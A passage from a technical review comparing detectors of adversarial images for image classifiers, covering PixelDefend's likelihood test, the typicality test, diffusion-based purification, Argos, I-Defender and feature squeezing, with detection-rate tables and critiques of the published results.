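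Kiani and colleagues later compared Argos with other detectors, including PixelDefend's, at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%. They used German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and a 16-class subset of ImageNet, all at 32 × 32 pixels. The number after FGSM or PGD is the budget on the scale from 0 to 255. A dash marks an attack that Kiani and colleagues left out because it rarely succeeded on the traffic signs.

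| Attack | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 47% | 14% | 8% |
| C&W | 73% | 98% | 77% |
| PGD, 4 | – | 98% | 15% |
| PGD, 8 | 84% | 99% | 46% |
| PGD, 16 | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| FGSM, 4 | – | 96% | 40% |
| FGSM, 8 | – | 99% | 73% |
| FGSM, 16 | 88% | 99% | 95% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector catches nearly every PGD example but only one in seven DeepFool examples. Its AUC against DeepFool is 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the ImageNet subset, where it catches 8% of examples, barely more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. Kiani and colleagues' adaptive attack, which keeps the likelihood normal, cut detection to 38% on the traffic signs, 13% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on the ImageNet subset.

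### Why the size of the change decides the result

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it alters the image very little. A rough calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows how much the size matters. Suppose PixelCNN's prediction for each pixel value is a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average cost of a clean value is then log₂(4.13σ) bits, and shifting the value by δ adds about

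δ² / (1.39σ²) bits

The number of extra bits grows with the square of the change, so halving the change cuts that number to a quarter. Kiani and colleagues' generative model averaged 2.94 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 4.60 on the ImageNet subset, which correspond to σ of about 1.9 and 5.9. The ImageNet photographs are harder to predict, so the same change stands out less.

| Change to each pixel value | Extra bits, CIFAR-10 | Extra bits, ImageNet subset |
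|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 54 | 5.4 |

The detector has to distinguish this increase in bits per dimension from the normal variation between clean images. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average CIFAR-10 image had 3.0 bits per dimension, and fewer than 2% of clean images had more than 4.5. An extra 3.3 would push the average image well past that level, while an extra 0.2 would leave it among thousands of ordinary images. On the ImageNet subset, the increase becomes substantial only at budgets of 8 and 16, and the detection rate for PGD rises from 15% to 46% and then 96%.

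The bell curve overstates how much large changes lower the likelihood, because PixelCNN gives more probability to unexpected values. The calculation also ignores the effect of changed pixels on later predictions. Independent noise makes neighbouring values harder to predict, whereas a smooth brightening shifts each value and its prediction together, and so lowers the likelihood only a little. By this calculation, changes should stand out more on the traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, because the signs average only 1.7 bits. This is true for DeepFool, but PGD with a budget of 8 is easier to detect on CIFAR-10, possibly because clean traffic signs vary more in likelihood.

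C&W also searches for a small change, yet the detector caught 98% of its examples on CIFAR-10. Kiani and colleagues set the attack's confidence parameter to 0.5, which requires more than just a change of label, and they group C&W with the attacks that make large changes.

Song and colleagues' second step, which they call purification, goes through the image in PixelCNN's order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 of it. The unmodified ResNet then classifies the result. With an attack budget of 8, purification raised the ResNet's accuracy from 6% to 80% against DeepFool, but only from 0% to 46% against PGD. It worked best on DeepFool's small changes, which are the hardest to detect. On clean images, it lowered accuracy from 92% to 85%.

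### Improbable does not mean abnormal

The detector assumes that abnormal images have low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with images from outside the model's training data set. They trained Glow, a generative model that also computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, then measured the likelihood it assigned to SVHN photographs of house numbers.

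| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.46 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.39 |
| A single constant colour | 0.59 |

Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training images, and gave blank images the highest likelihood. PixelCNN and a third type of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, and averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. PixelDefend's one-sided test would pass most of the house numbers and blank images. However, a model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

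Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to variance. Suppose two data sets have the same mean, and let c be the curvature of the log-likelihood there, which is negative at a peak. In one dimension, their approximation becomes

average log p (foreign) − average log p (training) ≈ ½ · c · (foreign variance − training variance)

If the foreign data vary less, the bracket is negative too, and the foreign images are more probable under the model. SVHN has roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 but a smaller variance. As the formula predicts, the researchers could raise the likelihood of images from either set by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey.

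A more general explanation is that generative models give simpler images higher likelihoods. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) tested images of random noise, averaging them over larger and larger blocks until each was a single colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. The paper also measured complexity by the size of the compressed image file. Across twelve data sets, the correlation between PNG file size and likelihood was −0.96 for a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on CIFAR-10.

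Their remedy is to subtract the complexity:

score = bits per dimension under the model − bits per dimension in the compressed file

A blank image needs few bits under the model but even fewer in a compressed file, so the score correctly marks it as unlike the training data. With this correction, using the FLIF compression format, the AUC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 rose from 0.083 to 0.929. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, it rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

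Serrà and colleagues did not test the correction on adversarial examples, where it may well help less. Adversarial noise makes an image harder to compress as well as less probable, so the subtraction could remove part of the evidence. The link between likelihood and complexity helps PixelDefend detect attacks that add fine noise, but it hurts when the attack is smooth or the clean image is already complex.

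### The typicality reply

One defence of likelihood is that the mistake lies in testing only for low values. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, using the example of a bell curve in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the mean, but when d is large, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about σ√d from the mean, because there is so much more space at that distance. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 1, this is about 55. A point at the mean has a higher density than any of these samples but would be a very unusual sample itself. Similarly, a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images of house numbers, even though it gives them a high likelihood.

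Their test therefore checks whether the likelihood is typical. It computes the average of −log p for a batch of M inputs and flags the batch if this is much higher or lower than the average for the training images. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from clean images that the model did not train on. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten. It wrongly rejected 1% of CIFAR-10 batches at both sizes.

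A detector of adversarial examples usually has to judge one image at a time, and a single image provides weaker evidence than a batch. The test also fails when two data sets have similar likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing, the test rejected only 1% of batches of letter images, even with 25 images per batch. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces.

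A typicality test does little to catch the small attacks that PixelDefend misses, because their likelihoods are already typical. It can even make detection worse. A very plain image has an unusually high likelihood, so an attack that adds a little noise moves that likelihood towards the average. At a fixed false-positive rate, some of a two-sided test's false alarms also fall on plain clean images, which leaves fewer for the improbable tail, where most detectable attacks lie.

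### Which clean images look improbable

Some kinds of clean image are more likely than others to fall below the threshold. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026), researchers sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by their estimated density under five different models, including PixelCNN++, Glow and a diffusion model. All five gave much the same order. The images with the highest density were smooth, uncluttered and easy to compress, and those with the lowest were busy, textured and irregular in composition.

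The researchers retrained three of the models on only the least probable 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which were complex, and the models still ranked simple images above complex ones. Before retraining, all three had assigned the lowest density to the same training image. Even a model trained to overfit a single complex image assigned that image a lower density than many simple images it had never trained on.

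For PixelDefend, this means false alarms and missed attacks have a common cause. With a threshold of 4.5 bits per dimension, a clean photograph of a bird among leaves might score 4.6 and raise a false alarm. A clean photograph of an aeroplane against a clear sky might score 2.0, so an attack that added 1.5 bits would still pass at 3.5. Comparing each image with its original would solve the problem, but the operator does not have the original. Retraining on more varied images may not help much either, because the order is so stable.

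### What diffusion models change

Diffusion models have largely replaced PixelCNN for generating images. They learn to remove noise step by step, and can generate an image from pure noise. This shift has changed purification more than detection. According to *NAPPure* (2025), most purification methods now use diffusion models. A common method adds noise to the suspect image, then uses the model to remove both that noise and the attacker's changes.

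Diffusion models have a practical drawback for detection because they don't give the likelihood directly, as PixelCNN does. They mainly learn the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. The survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that recovering the likelihood from this gradient can take a lot of computation and introduce errors, especially with high-dimensional data such as images.

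The preference for simple images also remains. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest likelihood and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Likelihood again correlated with compressed file size. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same preference in a model trained on ImageNet. Among 12,000 generated images, those with the highest likelihood showed simple objects on clean backgrounds, regardless of image quality.

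These corrections have also been applied to diffusion models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) introduced a likelihood ratio that corrects for complexity. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied the typicality test to single images, using a bound on the likelihood from a diffusion model, and reported significant gains in distinguishing SVHN and constant-colour images from the training data.

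Another approach computes the likelihood of an image's learned representation, a shorter list of numbers from a neural network, so that the texture of individual pixels counts for less. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that better density models generally detected foreign images better. The exception was the 200-class data set ImageNet-200, where a simple bell curve fitted to the representations beat the diffusion model. These experiments used foreign or synthetic images, which differ from normal data far more visibly than a DeepFool example does, so they give little reason to expect a newer generative model to catch the small changes that PixelDefend misses.

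## Argos: regenerating the image from its predicted label

Argos (Kiani et al., 2021) uses the classifier's predicted label to check an image. It redraws part of the image on the assumption that the label is correct. An attacked image still looks like its true class, so a part redrawn to fit the wrong label should clash with what surrounds it. PixelDefend's test doesn't use the label, so it gives a picture of a cat the same likelihood whether the classifier labels it "cat" or "dog".

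One example in the Argos paper is a "go straight" traffic sign altered so that the classifier labels it "go straight or turn right". The first redrawn copy looks like a blend of the two signs. Redrawn copies of unaltered signs look much like the originals.

A successful attack leaves the image with a wrong label whether the change is small or large, so in principle this evidence does not depend on the size of the change. If that held in practice, Argos would catch the DeepFool examples that PixelDefend misses.

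### Four partial copies

Argos redraws images with a conditional PixelCNN, which is PixelDefend's type of model with a class label ŷ as an extra input:

p(z | ŷ) = ∏ p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, ŷ)

Argos sets ŷ to the label that the classifier predicted. From a 32 × 32 image it then makes four copies, called views:

| View | Rows copied from the input | Regenerated rows |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1–8 and 17–32 | 9–16 |
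| Second | 1–16 and 25–32 | 17–24 |
| Third | 1–24 | 25–32 |
| Combined | 1–8 | 9–32, taken from the other three views |

For the first view, the model takes rows 1 to 8 as given and generates rows 9 to 16 one pixel at a time. It samples each pixel from the predicted probabilities, so two runs on the same image give slightly different views. The model generates the other two blocks, further down the image, in the same way. It can generate all three in parallel because each starts from rows of the original image.

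Kiani and colleagues say they chose this layout mostly by experiment. Working from the top down gave better views of clean images. Quality fell as the new rows got further from original pixels, because the model was then relying on its own earlier output. They therefore kept the blocks short. They used three blocks because the detector has no information about where the object is in the picture. Locating the object first would let Argos redraw only the relevant area, but an attacker might fool the locating step too.

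The layout has two drawbacks. The top quarter of the image never changes, so Argos tests little of an object that sits mostly there. PixelCNN also doesn't use anything below the pixel it is drawing, so the bottom edge of a new block may not line up with the original row beneath it, even when the label is right. Clean images therefore also differ from their views to some extent, and Argos has to detect when the difference is unusually large.

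A simpler detector could use the same model to compute the likelihood of the image under every possible label, and raise an alarm if another label gave a higher likelihood than the predicted one. Kiani and colleagues argued that images are too high-dimensional and complex for this to work well, citing earlier work on PixelCNN rather than a test of their own. Their argument is open to doubt, because comparing two labels on the same image largely cancels the effect of the image's complexity, which was PixelDefend's main problem. Argos also draws its views from the same conditional probabilities, so a label that hardly affects the likelihood should hardly affect any single new pixel. The advantage of drawing pixels may be that small effects build up, since one slightly doglike pixel makes the next more likely to be doglike.

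### The four measurements

Argos turns the image and its views into four numbers.

**Representation distance.** The classifier's second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, h(z), that represents the image. Argos computes the same list for the combined view G* and takes the L2 distance between the two:

D₁ = ‖h(z) − h(G*)‖₂

**Prediction disagreement.** Argos also runs the classifier on all four views and compares the class probabilities with those for the input. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), where p holds the probabilities for the input and q those for a view. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and large when the view makes the input's favoured classes improbable. The second measurement adds up the four divergences:

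D₂ = KL(f(z), f(G₁)) + KL(f(z), f(G₂)) + KL(f(z), f(G₃)) + KL(f(z), f(G*))

Here is an invented example with two classes. The figures are the probabilities of the label that the classifier gave to the input.

| Image | Input | First view | Second view | Third view | Combined view | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.82 |

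The classifier is equally confident about both inputs, so a confidence test could not separate them. The combined view contributes 1.15 of the adversarial image's total because three-quarters of that view is new.

**Image likelihood.** D₃ is the probability of the input under the generative model, as in PixelDefend.

**Representation likelihood.** D₄ is the probability density of h(z) given the predicted label. It comes from I-Defender, a detector that Zheng and Hong (2018) introduced in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties of Deep Neural Networks*. For each class, I-Defender collects the outputs of a hidden layer on clean training images and fits a Gaussian mixture to them, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

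p(h | class c) = w₁N₁(h) + w₂N₂(h) + … + w_K N_K(h)

It then flags an input if the density for the predicted class falls below that class's threshold. Argos uses the same kind of model, with eight bell curves per mixture, but feeds the density into its combined detector.

Zheng and Hong modelled a hidden layer instead of the image because the layer has far fewer dimensions, which makes its distribution easier to learn, and because a small change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the network. They compared I-Defender with Defense-GAN, which checks how closely a generative model can reproduce the input. For the weakest FGSM attack they tried on a set of clothing images, I-Defender's AUC was 0.930 and Defense-GAN's was 0.775.

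They also compared I-Defender on CIFAR-10 with a small detector network trained on one iterative attack, using a scale where random guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. The detector network scored 98 on the attack it was trained on but 49 on DeepFool, while I-Defender, which was not trained on any attacks, scored 88 on DeepFool.

Kiani and colleagues explain why representation likelihood complements image likelihood. DeepFool barely pushes an image over the decision boundary, so the image's representation falls at the edge of the false class, where the density is low. PGD pushes the image much further, so its representation can fall among those of normal members of the false class. In their tests of both older detectors on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate, I-Defender caught 53% of DeepFool examples and 23% of PGD examples with a budget of 8, whereas PixelDefend did far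 better on PGD than on DeepFool.

### Two forests and one threshold

Argos passes the four measurements to two models. One is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify the image as clean or adversarial. Its output is the share of trees that classify the image as clean. Kiani and colleagues trained it on only two attacks, DeepFool and PGD with a budget of 4, because these affect the measurements so differently.

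The other is an isolation forest, trained only on clean images and meant to catch attacks unlike those two. Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) and reported that it also works when the training data contain no anomalies. Each tree picks a measurement at random, splits the data at a random value, and repeats this until it has separated the points. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits.

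The isolation forest's trees can only split within the range of the training data. If an attacked image has a representation distance ten times that of any clean image, it follows the same branch as the clean image with the largest distance. If their other measurements match, the two images get the same score, and no threshold on that score alone can flag one without the other.

The detector adds the two outputs and compares the total with a threshold τ:

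label the input clean if P_RF(clean) + P_IF(clean) > τ

Thresholding the sum is less strict than requiring both models to be confident that the input is clean, which is how the paper describes the rule. With τ at 1.2, outputs of 0.95 and 0.35 pass, as do outputs of 0.65 and 0.65. If nearly all the random forest's trees vote "clean" on a new attack, a low output from the isolation forest may not be enough to raise an alarm.

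### A formula that appears to be reversed

There also seems to be a mistake in the printed formula for P_IF(clean). The usual isolation-forest score, as *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026) sets it out, is

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

where E[h] is the average number of splits needed to isolate the point, n is the number of training points per tree, and H(m) is roughly ln m + 0.577. The term c(n) is the number of splits to expect for an average point. According to *Extending Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection in Big Data via K-Means* (2021), a score near 1 suggests an anomaly and a score near 0 a normal point.

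With 256 points per tree, c(n) is 10.2, which gives these scores:

| Image | Average number of splits | s | 1 − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Average | 10.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Very ordinary | 14 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Kiani and colleagues use s as the probability that the input is clean, but in the next sentence they call it an anomaly score. Suppose the random forest outputs 0.5 for both images and τ is 1.0. The printed rule then passes the unusual image, with a total of 1.26, and flags the very ordinary one, with a total of 0.89. Replacing s with 1 − s corrects both decisions.

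This is probably a misprint, though a revised version of the paper has the same formula. The software could contain the same error and still achieve good detection rates, because the random forest can compensate for it. If the random forest gives an obvious attack 0.05 and an ordinary clean image 0.95, the printed rule produces totals of 0.81 and 1.34, which still separate the two. The error would do the most damage on attacks that the random forest does not recognise, which the isolation forest is meant to catch. The published code should show which version the experiments used, and anyone rebuilding Argos from the paper should use 1 − s.

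### Results at a 5% false-positive rate

Kiani and colleagues tested Argos on a wide ResNet, a standard image classifier, using the same three image sets as in their test of PixelDefend: the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 98% for GTSRB, 95% for CIFAR-10 and 74% for the ImageNet subset. They trained Argos on validation images, only 400 for the ImageNet subset, and tested it on separate images.

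They also used MIM, the momentum iterative method. It works like PGD, except that each step carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

Their main result is an average detection rate of 80.7% for Argos, 67.4% for PixelDefend and 37.7% for I-Defender. These averages include three tests of an adaptive attack. For the 29 tests of fixed attacks, the averages are 82.1%, 72.5% and 40.3%. The next table shows Argos's detection rate in each of these tests, with its lead over PixelDefend in percentage points. A dash marks an attack that rarely succeeded against the traffic-sign classifier.

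| Attack and budget | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 92% (+45) | 58% (+44) | 42% (+34) |
| C&W | 97% (+24) | 99% (+1) | 70% (−7) |
| PGD, 4 | – | 91% (−7) | 42% (+27) |
| PGD, 8 | 86% (+2) | 99% (0) | 64% (+18) |
| PGD, 16 | 88% (−11) | 99% (0) | 84% (−12) |
| MIM, 4 | – | 98% (0) | 51% (+32) |
| MIM, 8 | 86% (+7) | 99% (0) | 71% (+37) |
| MIM, 16 | 88% (−9) | 99% (0) | 72% (+38) |
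| FGSM, 4 | – | 99% (+3) | 48% (+8) |
| FGSM, 8 | – | 99% (0) | 75% (+2) |
| FGSM, 16 | 96% (+8) | 99% (0) | 89% (−6) |

The gain on DeepFool is large on all three data sets, but Argos still misses 42% of DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10 and 58% on the ImageNet subset, while rejecting 5% of clean images.

The comparison also favours Argos because its random forest trained on DeepFool and a PGD attack, while neither rival trained on any attack. The paper's conclusion describes Argos as using no prior knowledge of the attacks, which is true of the views but not of the complete detector. With those two attacks excluded, Argos averages 86%, PixelDefend 80% and I-Defender 41%. The remaining attacks still include MIM and PGD with larger budgets, which are closely related to the PGD attack in the training set. On C&W and FGSM alone, Argos averages 87% and PixelDefend 84%.

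PixelDefend catches more adversarial images than Argos in six of the 29 tests. Four of those six use a perturbation budget of 16, where the change is easy to see in the likelihood. Argos also uses that likelihood, but it does worse because the 5% of clean images it may reject must cover false alarms from all four of its measurements. PixelDefend can use the full 5% for likelihood alone, the measurement that works best in these tests.

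Some of the MIM results on the ImageNet subset look doubtful. When the budget doubles from 8 to 16, PixelDefend's detection rate stays at 34% and I-Defender's at 23%, and their AUCs do not change either. Against PGD, the same increase more than doubles PixelDefend's detection rate. Either MIM did not use the larger budget or someone copied figures from one row to the next, so Argos's 38-point lead there may not be real.

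A better argument for Argos is that it rarely fails badly. Its detection rate falls below 50% in three of the fixed-attack tests, all on the ImageNet subset, compared with nine for PixelDefend and twenty for I-Defender. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect may care more about this than about a few points on the average.

Kiani and colleagues also measured the classifier and detector as one system, counting an attacked image as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly or Argos rejects it. This accuracy rose from 14.0% to 81.3% on average across all the attacks, including the adaptive one. It covers only attacked images, so it doesn't reflect the 5% of clean images that Argos rejects.

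### What the views contribute

Kiani and colleagues ran the detector on CIFAR-10 with every combination of the four measurements to find out which ones matter. They report these results as AUCs rather than detection rates. Some of the results follow, with PGD at a budget of 4.

| Measurements | DeepFool | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation distance | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Prediction disagreement | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
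| Image likelihood | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Representation likelihood | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Both measurements from the views | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Both likelihoods | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

For each of these attacks, a single likelihood does about as well as the full detector. Representation likelihood reaches an AUC of 0.90 on DeepFool, compared with 0.92 for all four measurements together, and image likelihood matches or slightly beats the full detector on PGD and C&W. An operator who knew which attack to expect could get nearly the same AUC without generating any views.

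When the attack is unknown, adding the views to the two likelihoods raises the AUC from 0.84 to 0.92 on DeepFool and from 0.90 to 0.99 on C&W. Part of the gain on C&W may only offset a loss from combining the likelihoods, because together they do worse on that attack than either does alone. The views matter more against an attacker who knows the detector, where representation distance is the strongest single measurement.

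The ablation gives limited support to the idea that regeneration works regardless of the size of the perturbation. Representation distance is the most direct measure of how far the regenerated image departs from the original, but its AUC on DeepFool is only 0.54, close to guessing. DeepFool and PGD examples both have wrong labels, so this measure should work on both if the wrong label alone spoiled the views.

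Prediction disagreement does much better on DeepFool, possibly because DeepFool leaves images right next to the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance can change the prediction. Redrawing eight rows is a large disturbance, even if the new rows have nothing to do with the wrong label. Prediction disagreement may therefore be detecting the same instability as ML-LOO, in which case it would also flag clean images that the classifier is unsure about. The ablation cannot separate this explanation from an effect of the predicted label, because every view in it uses that label. Views drawn with no label, or with a random one, would show how much of the signal comes from the label.

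### Larger images and running time

Kiani and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 64 × 64 images, again at a 5% false-positive rate. The classifier's accuracy on clean images rose from 74% to 79%, and the generative model also did slightly better, at 3.97 bits per dimension instead of 4.60. Argos improved against some attacks and got much worse against others:

| Attack and budget | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
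|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 42% | 33% |
| C&W | 70% | 37% |
| PGD, 4 | 42% | 86% |
| PGD, 8 | 64% | 99% |
| PGD, 16 | 84% | 99% |
| FGSM, 4 | 48% | 38% |
| FGSM, 8 | 75% | 50% |
| FGSM, 16 | 89% | 57% |

Detection of MIM also rose, to between 84% and 99%. The researchers suggest that a larger image gives C&W and FGSM more room for adversarial changes, but PGD has the same extra room and became easier to detect.

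The FGSM result is especially hard to explain. FGSM with a budget of 16 shifts almost every pixel value by the full 16. This should add about 13 bits per dimension, by the same rough calculation as for PixelDefend, which should be easy to detect from the likelihood. PGD with the same budget changes pixels by at most 16, yet Argos catches 99% of its examples. The random forest may have learned patterns specific to PGD, which was in its training set, and given FGSM examples too many "clean" votes. The published figures for this image size cover only the complete detector, so they do not show which part failed.

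The larger image size also makes the views harder to generate well. Argos divides every image into quarters, so each new block is 16 rows deep, and its last rows are twice as far from the nearest original row above as they were in the smaller images. This may help explain the drop on DeepFool, where image likelihood helps little and Argos relies more on the views.

Argos is also slow. Kiani and colleagues report about 107 seconds for 100 images, or roughly one second each, even with a faster version of PixelCNN that reuses earlier computations. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second, so this is a long delay for a system that reads traffic signs. Each pixel depends on earlier ones, so a computer cannot generate the pixels of a block in parallel, whereas it can process ML-LOO's thousands of masked copies in batches. A block has 256 pixels in a 32 × 32 image and 12,544 in a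 224 × 224 image, so a block in the larger image takes 49 times as many steps.

### When the two classes look alike

Argos assumes that the true class and the false one look different. A truck altered to get the label "automobile" may break that assumption. A model continuing the picture as a car could draw wheels, windows and a road much like those already there, so the views would stay close to the original. The same could happen with the long-haired cat labelled "dog".

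Kiani and colleagues accept this limitation and blame it for the weaker results on the ImageNet subset, where the classifier often confuses similar classes even on clean images. But they argue that classes are usually quite distinct in security-critical applications, such as traffic sign recognition. They also argue that adversarial examples matter most where the classifier is otherwise reliable, because attacks are only part of the problem if it already gets a quarter of clean images wrong.

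Argos catches 92% of DeepFool examples on traffic signs, which partly supports this reply. But that figure is an average over GTSRB's 43 classes, and detection could be much worse for some pairs. The signs for speed limits of 30 and 80 differ in a single digit, which takes up a small patch of a 32 × 32 image, and confusing them could cause a crash. Some other safety-critical tasks, such as separating malignant moles from harmless ones, exist because the classes are hard to tell apart. The reply also relies on the pair of classes being random, but an attacker can often choose the false label and could pick one that resembles the true class.

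DeepFool tends to produce such pairs because it crosses the closest class boundary, as Zheng and Hong point out, and the class nearest to "truck" will often be "automobile". The low detection rates for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset could therefore come from the similarity of the classes, the small size of the change, or both. Attacking the same cat photographs twice with the same budget, once to get "dog" and once to get "truck", would show how much the similarity matters.

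## Feature squeezing, MagNet and ContraNet: comparing an input with a simplified or rebuilt copy

Argos takes about a second to redraw parts of one small image. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) instead made the copy with ordinary image filters, which need no training and very little time. Their detector runs the classifier on the input and the filtered copy, and flags the input if the two predictions differ too much. An attack depends on fairly precise pixel values, so a filter that changes them may undo the attack while leaving the object recognisable.

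### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues call the filters squeezers, and they tried three kinds:

- Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. For i bits, it multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result, and divides again. At 4 bits, 0.52 becomes 8/15, or 0.533.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window around it. This removes isolated extreme pixels but keeps edges fairly sharp.
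- Non-local means finds similar patches across a wider area of the image and averages them, so that random noise cancels out.

If g(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities, the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁

The score runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class before squeezing and of another afterwards. With several squeezers, the detector takes the highest score. Here is an invented example with three classes and two photographs of a cat, one of them altered.

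| Image | Version | Cat | Dog | Ship | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Input | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| Clean | Fewer colours | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Clean | Smoothed | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial | Input | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | – |
| Adversarial | Fewer colours | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial | Smoothed | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 1.24 |

To set the threshold, the operator scores a set of clean images and picks a value that no more than 5% of them exceed. For CIFAR-10 with all three squeezers combined, this value was 1.14, so the adversarial cat above would raise an alarm and the clean one would pass. Setting the threshold requires no adversarial examples, but Xu and colleagues chose which squeezers to combine by checking which combination caught the most attacks.

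A threshold of 1.14 is high. The score is twice the amount of probability that moves between classes, so 57% of the probability has to move before the detector flags an image. Suppose an attack stops just past the decision boundary, with "dog" at 0.55 and "cat" at 0.45. Even if smoothing makes the classifier certain of "cat", the score is only 1.10 and the detector misses the attack. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks for high confidence where they could, so their results provide little evidence about this case.

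The best combinations caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. The ImageNet rate is well above the intended 5%, which shows how far a threshold set on only about 450 clean photographs can miss its target. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing with a 2 × 2 window caught 84% alone, so the other two squeezers added almost nothing.

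The detector did poorly on two of the older attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 98% of examples from every version of C&W, but only 21% from FGSM and 55% from BIM, which is PGD started from the original image instead of a random point near it. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks make larger changes than the squeezers can undo, but leave the question to future research. Their explanation fits FGSM better than BIM, because BIM's average L2 change was 0.37, compared with 0.45 or more for the L∞ version of C&W, which the detector caught almost every time. Higher classifier confidence does not explain BIM's lower detection rate either, because average confidence was 95% on BIM examples and about 98% on those from the L∞ version of C&W.

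### How strong the filter should be

A squeezer has to change an adversarial image enough to undo the attack without changing the classifier's output on clean images. Xu and colleagues measured this by testing each squeezer at several strengths. The threshold in the next table is the score that at most 5% of clean images exceeded, so a higher threshold means the squeezer does more damage to clean images. The detection rate is averaged over all the attacks.

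| Squeezer | CIFAR-10: threshold | CIFAR-10: detected | ImageNet: threshold | ImageNet: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit colour | 0.33 | 31% | 0.35 | 61% |
| 4-bit colour | 0.79 | 45% | 0.80 | 66% |
| 3-bit colour | 1.78 | 41% | 1.44 | 75% |
| 2-bit colour | 1.997 | 2% | 1.95 | 29% |
| 1-bit colour | 1.9997 | 1% | 1.99 | 8% |
| 2 × 2 smoothing | 1.13 | 84% | 1.15 | 82% |
| 3 × 3 smoothing | 1.94 | 49% | 1.66 | 75% |

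At 5 bits, clean CIFAR-10 images barely change, and the classifier's accuracy on them falls only from 94.8% to 94.6%, but most attacks still work. At 1 bit, the filter ruins so many clean images that the threshold reaches the top of the scale, and hardly any attack can exceed it. The best setting is 4 bits for CIFAR-10 and 3 bits for ImageNet, and an operator would have to find it again for each data set.

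A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why mild rounding does so little. With 5 bits, the levels are about 8 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a pixel value by 2, the rounded value jumps by 8 about a quarter of the time and otherwise stays the same, so the average increase over many pixels is still 2. An attack whose effect adds up across thousands of pixels therefore survives the rounding, with some added noise.

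MNIST is an exception because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. If an attack raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, rounding to one bit still sets it to 0. One-bit colour caught 90% of attacks on MNIST, with a threshold of only 0.0005.

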